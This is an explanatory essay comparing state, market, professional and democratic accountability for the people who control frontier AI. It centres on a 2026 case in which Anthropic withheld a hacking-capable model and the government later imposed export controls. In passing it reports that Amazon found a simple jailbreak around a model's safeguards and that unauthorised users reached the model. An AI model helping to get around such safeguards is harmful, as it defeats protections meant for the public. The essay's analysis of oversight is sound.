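# Who should guard the guardians of powerful AI: state, market, professional and democratic accountability compared

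## What it means to hold the controllers of AI to account

The controllers of AI are the small number of executives, directors, owners and officials who decide how to build the most capable artificial intelligence systems, when to release them and who may use them. Holding them to account means making them explain these decisions and bear consequences for them, and the debate is about who should be able to do that. It is a modern form of an old problem in political thought, how to guard the guardians. A guardian is anyone whose task is to keep a power in check and who thereby holds power too. The four competing answers are state regulation, market discipline, self-governance by the industry and its workers, and democratic contestation. A decision that the American company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 shows what is in dispute.

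### The Mythos decision

Anthropic is a frontier developer, a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level of the day. Its model Claude Mythos Preview proved unusually good at breaking into software. According to Anthropic's system card, the technical report published with the model, Mythos could find and exploit "zero-day" vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Defenders can use this skill to find and fix flaws, but attackers can use it to break in. According to Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026), 99 per cent of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched in mid-April.

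Anthropic therefore kept Mythos from general release and chose which organisations would get it, on terms that limited its use to cybersecurity work. Its *Project Glasswing* page lists eleven launch partners besides Anthropic, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorganChase, and mentions over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

Accounts differ on who knew beforehand. Julie Guirado, who directs the Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit, wrote in Persuasion (2026) that nobody notified a regulator in advance, that no independent body evaluated the model and that Anthropic decided "alone" what to do about the danger. But a company spokesperson said Anthropic had briefed senior officials across the US government on the model's offensive and defensive uses before any external release, heise online reported in *US government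 met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout*. An Anthropic official told Axios that the company had been briefing the Commerce Department and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend American infrastructure against hackers, but would not say whether it had briefed the Pentagon, with which it was feuding. Anthropic also said government organisations were among the outside groups that tested the model.

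If "regulator" means any public body, Guirado's claim is too strong. It is more defensible in a narrower sense, because a briefing gave officials information but nothing to decide, and it did not give all of them the means to check what they heard. Two weeks after the launch, CISA still had no access to Mythos, as Axios reported in *Scoop* (2026), although the National Security Agency was using it and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre was reportedly examining it. The public heard last, and by 7 April the launch partners had already used the model for several weeks. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, a critical post on the company's conduct, takes this timing from Anthropic's own announcement.

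### Who could have overruled it

Anthropic's leadership and board could have decided not to withhold the model. The company stated in a footnote to the system card that its decision did not stem from the requirements of its published safety policy.

No federal official had the power of approval. President Biden had ordered developers to test new models for safety and share the results with the government before release, but President Trump revoked that order on the first day of his second term, as Platformer recounts in *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Officials could still object. In late April the White House told Anthropic that it opposed a plan to add roughly 70 companies to the list, which would have brought the total to about 120, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The White House cited security and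 a shortage of computing power. In a statement included in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), Anthropic answered that computing power was "not a constraint" and that it was discussing further recipients with the government. In early June the company opened the model to more than 150 organisations.

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a Mythos-class model with added safeguards, to the general public. Less than three months earlier, Axios noted in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company had judged no existing safeguards sufficient. On 12 June the government intervened under export-control law. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could have the Mythos or Fable models, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls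 to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. Anthropic then switched both models off for every customer. According to Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026), the government acted because Amazon had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic called the method simple and said that other public models had similar weaknesses.

Commerce withdrew the order on 30 June. Lutnick wrote in a letter, described in Mint's *‘We'll begin restoring access tomorrow’*, that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases for future models as well.

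Commerce may not have had this power at all. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identified the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the likeliest basis. That act lets the department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Officials had used such notices fairly regularly for shipments of chips to China, but never on this scale. An essay for the Harvard Law Review blog found it hard to fit access to a model within what the rules mean by "export" and "release". It seems, then, that nobody could have overruled Anthropic in April by an established procedure, though Commerce could perhaps have done so by an improvised one. Even then, the department could only have stopped Anthropic from sharing Mythos, not given the model to a hospital or a small bank that Anthropic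 had left off the list.

### Who the guardians are

Two groups claimed the role of guardian in these months. Anthropic's leaders presented themselves as careful stewards. Jack Clark, a co-founder, said that "the government has to know about this stuff", and the company's spokesperson called early briefings "a priority from the start". Some outsiders agreed. The editorial *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat*, which Bloomberg Government carried in April 2026, praised a "public-spirited process". The other group was the officials who would oversee the company. By the end of June they were deciding which organisations could use an advanced model, much as Anthropic had in April, and OpenAI, a rival developer, had limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of vetted partners at the officials' request. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not mind the safety testing. "I just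 don't like the idea of the government picking the customers," he wrote, as quoted in CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. The same complaint applies when a company picks the customers, which raises the worry that every guardian needs another guardian, without end.

Few people are involved. About a week before the Mythos launch, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly discussed AI security in one call with seven chief executives. Five of the seven ran AI developers or their close backers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI. Roles also overlap. Amazon was a launch partner for Mythos, sold access to the model through its cloud service, and supplied the finding that led the government to halt Fable.

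The stakes have grown as the models have become more capable, though outsiders have trouble judging by how much. Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, showed that eight much smaller models could detect one of the flaws that Anthropic had presented as a frontier discovery (The Next Web, *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*, 2026). The demonstration does not refute Anthropic's claims, because detecting a known bug is easier than finding it unprompted and building an attack on it. But it does show that officials and the public had to weigh a grave warning using evidence that came mostly from the company issuing it.

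### Bovens's test

"Accountability" often serves as a loose term of praise. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, complained that the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), gave it a narrower meaning, which many later writers have adopted. Accountability in his sense is a relationship between an actor and a forum, the forum being the person or body to whom the actor owes an account: a court, a parliament, an auditor, a professional tribunal. He breaks the relationship into seven conditions:

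1. there is a relationship between an actor and a forum;
2. the actor is under an obligation
3. to explain and justify
4. its conduct;
5. the forum can ask questions;
6. the forum can pass judgement;
7. the actor may face consequences.

The last condition requires only that consequences be possible. A minister who satisfies parliament and keeps her post has still been accountable, because parliament could have forced her out. Consequences may be formal, such as a fine or a veto, or informal, such as a ruined reputation. The forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman usually cannot punish anyone, but parliament can act on the ombudsman's findings.

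*Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) illustrates the conditions with Magna Carta, the charter that English barons forced on King John in 1215. Twenty-five elected barons formed the forum. Any four of them could bring a grievance to the king and claim redress, and if he gave none, the barons could use force. Kun holds that there is no accountability without this final step, the sanction.

Several related ideas do not meet the test. Transparency gives a forum information, but a company can publish a long report that nobody has the standing to question. Consultation gathers views before a decision but does not oblige anyone to justify the outcome. Responsibility and good intentions are qualities of the actor, and an actor, such as a kind absolute monarch, may have both in full while answering to nobody.

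### The test applied

Anthropic's April decision does well on explanation. The system card runs to more than 240 pages and includes admissions against the company's interest, such as that it had discovered oversights late in its own evaluations. But the company had mostly imposed the duty to explain on itself. Bovens accepts self-imposed obligations, so this does not fail the test outright, but it gives the company considerable say over what it must explain and when. For example, company policy required a published discussion of risk when Anthropic "publicly" deployed a much more capable model, but did not define the word. The critical post on Anthropic's conduct argues that the duty probably arose when the launch partners got Mythos, weeks before Anthropic published anything. That reading is contestable, and although a reader could raise the point, no one had the authority to rule on it.

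Officials could question the company in meetings, and the White House passed a judgement of sorts when it opposed the wider rollout. The arrangement was weakest on consequences. No statute set a penalty for choosing the wrong partners or letting the model leak, and Guirado reports that unauthorised users did get into Mythos within weeks. Bad publicity and an angry government also count as consequences on Bovens's definition, so Anthropic was weakly accountable in April, to officials who had little leverage beyond their displeasure. Anthropic may also have acted well, but the test measures its relationship with those officials, and a good decision would not have given them any more power to correct the next one.

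Lutnick's order had the opposite defect. Its consequences were immediate and severe, but the government at first published neither the order nor its reasons, and more than a hundred technology executives had to plead by letter for its withdrawal. Anthropic accepts that government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided it does so through an open and fair "statutory process" (reproduced in EIN Presswire, *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5*, 2026).

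It is also hard to decide who should answer, because so many people contribute to an organisation's conduct that outsiders cannot tell whom to blame. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. Anthropic's system card names an office, the Responsible Scaling Officer, that makes the final determination on risk, but it records only that "we decided" on the release. A forum can treat the company as a single actor, hold its chief executive answerable for everyone, or trace what each individual did. Treating the company as a single actor is easiest, but it may not hold the individuals who made the choice to account.

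### Before or after, and to whom

Some checks operate before a decision and others attach consequences after it. Guirado proposes one of each: compulsory testing by independent evaluators before release, and legal liability for foreseeable harm afterwards. Bovens reserves the word accountability for the second kind and treats orders, licences and rules as part of the wider category of control. He concedes that the distinction is not sharp. Actors who expect a hostile hearing adjust their plans in advance, and a parliamentary committee may make a minister defend a position before she negotiates on it. The difference matters for AI because the two kinds of check fail in different ways. An inspector who must approve a release needs to know about it in time and understand the model well enough to judge it. A court can wait for the facts before awarding damages, but damages work only if money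 can repair the harm and the defendant can pay. Those conditions may not hold for catastrophic risks, which Anthropic defines as starting at more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage from a single incident.

The other distinction concerns who is entitled to the account. In a parliamentary democracy, voters delegate power to representatives, who delegate it to ministers, who delegate it to civil servants, and each answers to whoever delegated the power. In a company, managers answer to the board and the board answers to the shareholders. Courts and professional tribunals, however, judge people to whom they never gave power. Kun would go further and make AI accountable to everyone it affects. In the Mythos case, those who had delegated power were a very different group from those who felt its effects. Anthropic's shareholders had entrusted their money to its managers, but people who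 rely on the world's operating systems had made no such choice. American voters had at least elected the president whose commerce secretary signed the June order. The foreign users it shut out had no vote and no place in the negotiations.

### Four answers

Supporters of state regulation want legislatures to set binding duties for frontier developers and to empower a public agency to inspect and fine developers and, where necessary, stop a release. Developers would be accountable to that agency, which would be accountable to the courts and the legislature.

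Market discipline relies on customers, investors and insurers, who can refuse to deal with a developer they do not trust. Its advocates expect competition to make careless developers lose business and to keep any single company from dictating terms to everyone else.

Those who favour self-governance would have the people who understand the technology best hold its controllers to account. Developers could bind themselves to common standards through a body they fund, or AI workers could form a profession with its own code of conduct and the standing to refuse an employer's instructions.

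Under democratic contestation, the people who live with the results of a company's or agency's decision should be able to challenge it afterward through elections, lawsuits, public hearings or protest. Someone with the power to change the decision should have to listen and act.

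## Whether every guardian needs another guardian

The question "who will guard the guards themselves?" comes from the *Satires* of the Roman poet Juvenal, written in the late first and early second centuries. He was writing about marital fidelity, not government. In the sixth satire, a man's friends tell him to lock his wife indoors, and he objects that a clever wife will start by seducing the guards. In 1899 an Oxford undergraduate found a manuscript with a longer version, in which the guards keep the woman's secrets in exchange for sex. Scholars dispute whether Juvenal wrote the extra lines, but they describe a problem that recurs in modern theory: guards can make deals with the people they guard, who have reason to want their silence.

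Plato was more hopeful some five centuries before Juvenal. In the *Republic*, Socrates describes an ideal city under a class of guardians. When he says that a guardian must not get drunk, Glaucon agrees that it would be absurd for a guardian to need a guard. The economist Leonid Hurwicz contrasted this optimism with Juvenal's cynicism in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007).

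Plato gives reasons for trusting the guardians. The city trains them from childhood in music, poetry and gymnastics, and tests whether fear or pleasure can shake their loyalty to the common good. They may not own land, gold or private houses, and they eat together and receive only what they need to live. They also grow up with a myth, the "noble lie", that the gods mixed gold into their souls, so they do not need human gold. The education is meant to remove the wish to abuse power, and the ban on property removes much of what a guardian could gain by abusing it.

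### Why good character is not enough

Some people behave well without supervision. Hurwicz used the term "intervenors" for people whose ethics rule out corruption and who have the power or standing to discourage it in others. He thought they existed but were rare, and had certain judges in mind. A society runs into difficulty when it relies on such people alone.

Good character may not last. Fukuyama (2014) observes in *What Is Political Development?* that people usually cannot trust unconstrained rulers to serve the common good forever. Even a ruler who does will have successors who may not. Somebody must also choose and examine the guardians, and Plato's examiners hold at least as much power as the guardians they approve.

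Honest guardians can also be incompetent. *On Accountability and Hierarchy*, by the political scientists Bendor and Swistak (2024), gives the example of Kaiser Wilhelm II, who knew too little about military matters to review the German General Staff in the First World War and answered to neither parliament nor voters. The generals sidelined him in 1916, and two of them, Hindenburg and Ludendorff, then ran the government in practice without answering to anyone either.

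Moreover, outsiders can observe conduct but not motives, as with Anthropic's leaders in the Mythos case. These doubts apply to any claim that specially qualified people should rule, an idea the political scientist Robert Dahl called "guardianship".

### The regress as an argument

If character is not enough, guardians need supervision, and so do their supervisors. The regress rests on five premises that cannot all be true:

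1. Anyone who holds power over others needs a reviewer.
2. Reviewing people is a form of power over them.
3. Nobody can be their own reviewer.
4. Review never runs in a circle: if A reviews B, directly or through others, then B does not review A.
5. The number of people is finite.

Bendor and Swistak prove that in any finite organisation, either someone goes without review or review runs in a cycle somewhere. If we trace review from any official to her reviewer, and then to the reviewer's reviewer, each step must reach someone new unless there is self-review or a circle, and a finite organisation eventually runs out of people. An infinite organisation would avoid the problem, because official 2 could review official 1, official 3 could review official 2, and so on. Adding an outside agency does not help, because the agency then has no reviewer.

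For much of history, the usual solution was to exempt someone from review. Kings claimed to answer only to God, who was perfect and so needed no judge, and Plato in effect exempts his guardians. Most modern solutions instead allow guardians to review one another in a circle. But the theorem concerns only who reviews whom. A reviewer may never look, or may take bribes, so a solution also has to explain why guardians would do their job.

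### Enforcement without a final guardian

Hurwicz looked for the explanation in game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which nobody gains by changing only their own. Some economists inferred that rules with a Nash equilibrium enforce themselves. Hurwicz disagreed, because the calculation usually covers only moves the rules allow. A tax inspector may have no better lawful option than an honest assessment and still do better by taking a bribe. Hurwicz distinguished the legal game from the "true game", which includes illegal moves. Enforcement succeeds if obeying the law is still the better choice in the true game, for guardians as well as everyone else.

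An invented example shows how this can happen without a final guardian. Suppose a supervisor can take $10,000 to overlook her staff's corruption, and losing her post would cost her $200,000. If other officials do their duty and she faces a 20 per cent chance of exposure and dismissal, her expected loss is $40,000 and she does better to refuse. The others are in the same position, so each does best by enforcing the rules as long as the rest do. If the others are corrupt and her risk drops below 5 per cent, she does better to take the bribe, so general corruption is as stable as general honesty. Hurwicz accepts that a normally law-abiding person may gain nothing by obeying the law when everyone else breaks it. The regress can therefore stop, but that depends on what officials expect of one another.

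Hurwicz's example is an agency whose staff took bribes and passed a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a percentage to theirs. Senior judicial officials arranged a sting that led to arrests and prosecutions. These officials were not elected, but many had higher ambitions, and the case helped their careers and protected them from blame. Where supervisors are elected, voters can also check them by voting them out. Hurwicz suggests that American prohibition, which officials never enforced effectively, may have been a rule that its society could not sustain.

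Both remedies depend on information. The judicial officials needed a sting to get their evidence, and voters cannot punish a bribe they never hear about. A Nash equilibrium means only that no guardian can gain by changing course alone, so it does not protect against several guardians who agree to cheat together.

### Paying an inspector to look

Checking takes effort, and often only the inspector knows whether he really looked. In *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, the economist David Rahman (2012) proposed a contract for this situation, which an earlier working paper (Rahman 2010) illustrates with a restaurant. Ann, the owner, pays Bob to compare the till with the bills every night. If she offers a bonus for reporting a mismatch, or for reporting none, he can give that report without counting. A flat wage gives him no reason to lie, but no reason to count either. Rahman's solution is for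 Ann to secretly take money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on the others only if he reports none. Bob has to count to know which report will earn his wage.

Suppose now that a public agency hires an inspector to check the safety reports that AI developers file. A proper check costs him $1,000 in time and effort. The agency secretly plants a serious error in 5 per cent of the reports and pays a bonus whenever he finds one and can point to it. His expected bonus from a check is 5 per cent of the full amount, so it covers his costs only if the bonus is at least $20,000:

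0.05 × $20,000 = $1,000.

With a smaller bonus, he is better off signing the reports without reading them. In general, the bonus must be at least the cost of checking divided by the share of reports with a planted error. If the agency plants errors in 1 per cent of reports, it must offer $100,000, and at 0.1 per cent it must offer $1 million. Under Rahman's contract, the organiser can make planted errors as rare as they like, but the payments grow without limit as the errors become rarer, and Rahman concedes that real budgets may not cover them.

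The sum changes if the inspector only has to tick "error" or "no error". He could then tick "error" every time and collect $20,000 on one report in twenty without reading any. To prevent this, the agency must also pay about $1,053 for each correct "no error", which he earns on the other 95 per cent. At these minimum payments his options come out level:

| What the inspector does | Expected pay per report | Cost | Net |
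|---|---|---|---|
| Checks and reports truthfully | $2,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Ticks "error" without checking | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Ticks "no error" without checking | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |

If the agency raises both payments slightly, checking becomes the inspector's best choice, because only an inspector who checks can collect both kinds. The agency should also pay him for real errors that he can demonstrate. Otherwise he loses $1,053 by reporting a real error in a file where the agency planted nothing.

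Contracts of this kind exist. Rahman notes that the American airport security agency superimposes images of bombs on its inspectors' screens, and that police departments have dropped wallets of marked money near patrol officers to see whether the officers hand them in. Field experiments on auditors also suggest that how inspectors are paid affects what they report.

But someone must plant the faults. In the example, the agency has to choose files at random, make the planted errors resemble real ones, keep their locations secret, and pay the bonuses afterwards. Rahman assumes that the organiser will keep to the contract. In a version with two workers, he argues that nobody needs to monitor the organiser, because the workers and the monitor pay one another and the organiser has no money at stake. The organiser then has no reason to save on bonuses, but could still be tempted by a bribe. The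 economist Bruno Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, points out that the organiser and the party under inspection could collude to corrupt the scheme. For instance, an official might agree to plant nothing in one developer's reports, and an inspector who learned of this would have little reason to read them.

Rahman calls collusion a "notable weakness" of his contracts. In his main model, the worker knows when he has secret orders to shirk, and if he tells the monitor, neither of them needs to make any effort. Rahman can adjust the payments so that the worker has no reason to volunteer this information, but he cannot stop the monitor from buying it when there is only one worker.

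### Rival powers and circles of guardians

James Madison sought to prevent collusion by giving guardians opposed interests. In *Federalist* 51, a 1788 essay defending the proposed American constitution, he argued that each branch of government needs both the legal means and the personal motives to resist the others, and that its members should depend on the other branches as little as possible for their appointments and pay. A legislator who resists a president's overreach then protects her own position, and the public benefits whether or not she is public-spirited. Madison also wanted two legislative chambers and two levels of government, though he regarded dependence on the people as the primary control.

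In the formal model in *Guarding the guardians* (Guimaraes and Sheedy, 2017), self-interested rulers would like to promise to respect people's rights, but once in power they would prefer to break that promise. Sharing power makes the promise credible because more people benefit from the existing order and will defend it.

The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite (2006), in *Accountability and Responsibility Through Restorative Justice*, turned the idea into a general design. He argues that a hierarchy can deal with a corrupt guardian at the top only by adding another above. Police departments and whole states, he writes, "are like fish; they rot from the head down". He proposes arranging guardians in a circle so that each can check every other. For example, a prosecutor might check a meeting between offenders and victims that abused its power, and a court, the media, a human rights group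 or an ombudsman might check the prosecutor.

The number of guardians who can see each act matters. Hurwicz imagined a simpler circle in which guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 watches guard 3. If guard 1 steals, only guard 2 is watching. Guard 3 may notice that guard 2 kept quiet, but guard 1 reports on guard 3 and can offer leniency in return for silence. Strulovici objects to the design partly because monitors have indirect control over their own monitors. In Braithwaite's version with five guardians, a thief has to silence four watchers, any one of whom can expose the theft.

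Strulovici also modelled bribery in a chain of monitors, where each one investigates the previous one's accusation and can sell his silence if he finds it false. To prevent the sale, his reward for reporting must at least equal the fine the report would bring. Otherwise, both sides gain from a deal. But a large reward tempts him to invent accusations, so the fine for doing so must be larger still, because the next monitor will sometimes miss the invention. Suppose the original offence carries a $100,000 fine and an investigation catches 80 per cent of invented accusations. Even if every monitor investigates, the second one's reward must reach $125,000 and the eleventh's must exceed $930,000. If rewards have any fixed ceiling, honest monitoring collapses along the whole chain, and Strulovici concludes that "no one" will guard the guardians.

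His result holds for monitors with no ethical motives, in a chain where every neighbouring pair can strike a deal. He concludes that institutions depend on some people behaving ethically, which partly vindicates Plato. A few intervenors in the right places can break the chain of deals, though nobody can be sure in advance where they are.

Threats can silence a guardian, just as bribes can. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) studies a monitor who fears retaliation from the person he reports on. If the authorities act only when he complains, their action reveals to the culprit that he complained. He can therefore report less when the authorities respond more readily to his complaints.

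Adding guardians does not help much if they have the same interests. In *A Fourth Branch of the State?*, the legal scholar Tarun Khaitan (2023) proposes that bodies protecting constitutional rules should be independent of those who would gain from breaking the rules and accountable to those with an interest in upholding them. Amazon fit this standard poorly as a guardian of Fable's safety because it sold Anthropic's models.

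Guardians who share an outlook may also make the same mistake without being bribed. Braithwaite accepts that people who deliberate face to face are prone to groupthink, and he wants an outside power to check each group. He cites Declan Roche's research on 25 restorative justice programmes in six countries, which found that participants in the meetings more often prevented overly harsh outcomes, while courts and prosecutors more often prevented overly lenient ones. This is evidence that different guardians catch different errors, though it comes from small meetings about crimes, where participants could see and question one another.

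### Citizens as the last guardians

A large public is harder to bribe or threaten than a few officials. Bendor and Swistak give a structural reason for including the public as a reviewer. Two officials who review each other answer to nobody as a pair. If every group, as well as every individual, must have an outside reviewer, then a path of review has to run from each person to every other. Mass elections help to create those paths, but they also mean that amateurs will sometimes judge specialists. Bendor and Swistak argue that this is unavoidable in any modern state, including authoritarian ones, because no leader is an expert in everything.

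Citizens also have to act together. In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997), the political scientist Barry Weingast treats the defence of rights as a coordination problem. Officials respect limits only when doing so is in their interest, which requires that they expect citizens to resist violations jointly. As an invented example, suppose a ruler takes property worth 3 from one of two groups, resistance costs each group 1, and it succeeds only if both resist. The victims spend 1 to save 3 if the other group helps, but lose 4 if they resist alone. The other group has lost nothing yet, so it will spend 1 to defend its neighbours only if it expects to need the same help later. A ruler can exploit this by leaving one group alone or giving it a share of what was taken.

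Weingast applies his argument to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688. Whigs and Tories had long disagreed about the king's powers, but they united against James II and then set limits on the crown in a Declaration of Rights. A written limit helps because each group knows when the other will think the ruler has exceeded it.

Hadfield and Weingast (2014) argue more generally in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* that ordinary people can punish wrongdoing by withdrawing cooperation or damaging a reputation, but they need a shared standard of what deserves punishment and an institution that can state it. The standard should be stable, open, clear and universal. Hadfield and Weingast admit that they do not know how to build such a system where none exists. Because Anthropic's policy did not define "publicly", customers, employees and voters had no shared standard for judging whether the company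 had published its discussion of Mythos's risks too late.

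## The case for state regulation

A statute can provide the shared standard that was missing in the Mythos case. It sets out in advance what a developer must do and what happens if it does not. Supporters of state regulation add that only a state has the power to make an unwilling company comply.

### What only a state can do

A state can demand a developer's test results under threat of a penalty, whereas the developer can refuse a request from a journalist or customer. A state can also forbid a release, fine the company and prosecute executives who lie.

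The state can also bind every competitor at once, which matters because a developer that is cautious alone can lose business to its rivals. Suppose two developers are deciding whether to spend two months on safety tests before a release. If both test, each earns $1 billion. If only one tests, it loses customers to its rival and earns $400 million, while the rival earns $1.4 billion. If neither tests, accidents put customers off and each earns $700 million. Each developer earns more by skipping the tests, whatever the other does, although both would earn more if both tested than if neither did. A fine can change this if its expected cost exceeds $400 million, the most a developer can gain by skipping. If the regulator catches one violation in four, the fine must exceed $1.6 billion. The state therefore needs large penalties or inspectors who are good at finding violations.

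Anthropic's actions in November 2026 show the limits of what one company can do alone. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and safety. He could only encourage competitors to take similar steps, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

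A government under the rule of law must also obey its own rules. An agency acting under a statute has to show that the statute authorizes its action, follow a set procedure and defend its decision in court. In June the Commerce Department stopped Anthropic's models under export-control law, which Congress did not write for AI safety and which may not have covered the case. Two days earlier, Amodei had called for a legal power to block dangerous models. A government can abuse such a power, but a statute at least gives a developer grounds to challenge the abuse.

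Supporters also argue that the public should decide which AI risks to accept. *Big Tech should not get to decide unilaterally which AI risks the public will bear*, an opinion article in The Business Times, holds that elected officials should assess the risks society faces. Its claim that no other sector lets companies judge the safety of their own products is too strong. American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and the regulator can order a recall of vehicles that do not, while aircraft makers and drug companies need approval before they sell their products. Proposals for AI are similarly divided between self-certification and prior approval.

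### Approval before release

Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposes regulating frontier AI much as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft, with compulsory testing and a government power to block or reverse a release. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published alongside the essay, sets out a procedure in more detail.

The framework would cover developers that use more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. They would publish a safety framework, a risk report every six months, and a system card whenever they made a significantly more capable model generally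 available. Each year they would certify to a government agency that they had followed their safety framework. They would have 15 days to report a critical incident, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned).

An outside evaluator would receive the unredacted reports and access to the developer's most capable models. It would then publish a review saying whether it agreed with the developer's account of the risks. The agency could act on any of four violations:

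1. the developer has not completed or published a required document or evaluation;
2. the evaluator is unqualified or has a conflict of interest;
3. the evaluator did not have enough time or access;
4. the developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe even with safeguards in place.

The agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrects the violation, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Anthropic also offers legislators several ways to restrain the agency, such as barring it from acting on its own assessment of risk, or requiring it to ask a court for every remedy, with temporary orders when a catastrophe is imminent.

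Anthropic's framework is looser than aviation law, because a developer could release a model without waiting for a decision, whereas an aircraft maker cannot sell a new design until the FAA has certified it. The evaluator's published review covers the half-yearly risk report, and a system card is due only when a model becomes generally available. Anthropic's April release of Mythos to selected partners would therefore not have required a system card, and the public could have waited up to six months for the next risk report.

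On 30 November, Amodei moved closer to supporting prior approval by proposing mandatory risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally. He also raised the possibility of making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successor.

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, goes further and would license the companies themselves, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). An AI company worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, and a smaller one would need one from a new federal authority. Charters would need reapproval every ten years, and executives would sign quarterly safety certifications under penalty of perjury. Developers would also have to show that high-risk systems are safe in isolated government testing facilities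 and get federal approval before releasing them.

If the regulator is slow, Jayapal's plan keeps a model off the market, while Anthropic's framework allows its release. The choice between them depends partly on whether delay or early release is worse. Delay deprives the public of whatever good the model would have done, such as finding flaws in software. An early release can do harm that no later order can reverse, especially if someone copies the weights.

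### Duties enforced afterwards

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets developers release general-purpose models without permission but requires them to meet continuing duties. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can perform many different tasks. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the duties through its AI Office and has been able to punish breaches since 2 August 2026.

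Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and give information to businesses that build on their models, with some exceptions for open models. They must also publish a summary of the content they used for training. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines for these reports, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms.

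The AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints. A panel of independent scientists can alert it to a danger. The Commission can then require a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine the provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

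For a developer with $50 billion in turnover, the largest fine would be $1.5 billion. In the example of the two developers, that fine would be slightly too small if the Commission caught one violation in four, but large enough if it caught one in three.

| | Anthropic's framework | EU AI Act | Jayapal's charter plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a developer wait for permission? | No | No | Yes, for high-risk systems |
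| What must it report? | Test results, risk reports, incidents | Technical documentation, systemic risk, serious incidents | Quarterly safety certifications, test evidence |
| Who judges? | An outside evaluator, then an agency, possibly then a court | The Commission, with later review by a court | Federal authorities |
| What can follow? | Fines, a ban on further models, limits on existing ones | Fines, restriction, withdrawal or recall | Refusal of approval |

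Europe's after-the-fact law gives officials more discretion than Anthropic's plan, despite the comparison with aviation. The Commission can act on its own assessment and defend it in court later, while the agency in Anthropic's plan might have to rely on someone else's finding and persuade a judge before acting.

### The United States in December 2026

Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by 2 December 2026. In a June executive order, President Trump asked some developers to give the government 30 days to review frontier models before release, according to Mitchell in *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. The review is voluntary, so developers can legally refuse it.

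California, New York and Illinois have gone further. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents and post a transparency report before releasing a powerful new model, as eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53* describes. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation but cannot use the law to block a release. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026. Amodei, whose company supported all three laws, calls them transparency legislation. In November California published recommendations for mandatory safety standards, which are not yet law.

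Several federal proposals would add a power to stop a model:

| Proposal | Power over models | Status |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte, Republican; Trahan, Democrat) | The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Introduced in the House on 23 July; Trahan is rewriting it |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu, Democrat; Moran, Republican) | The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown | Introduced in the House on 23 July; in committee |
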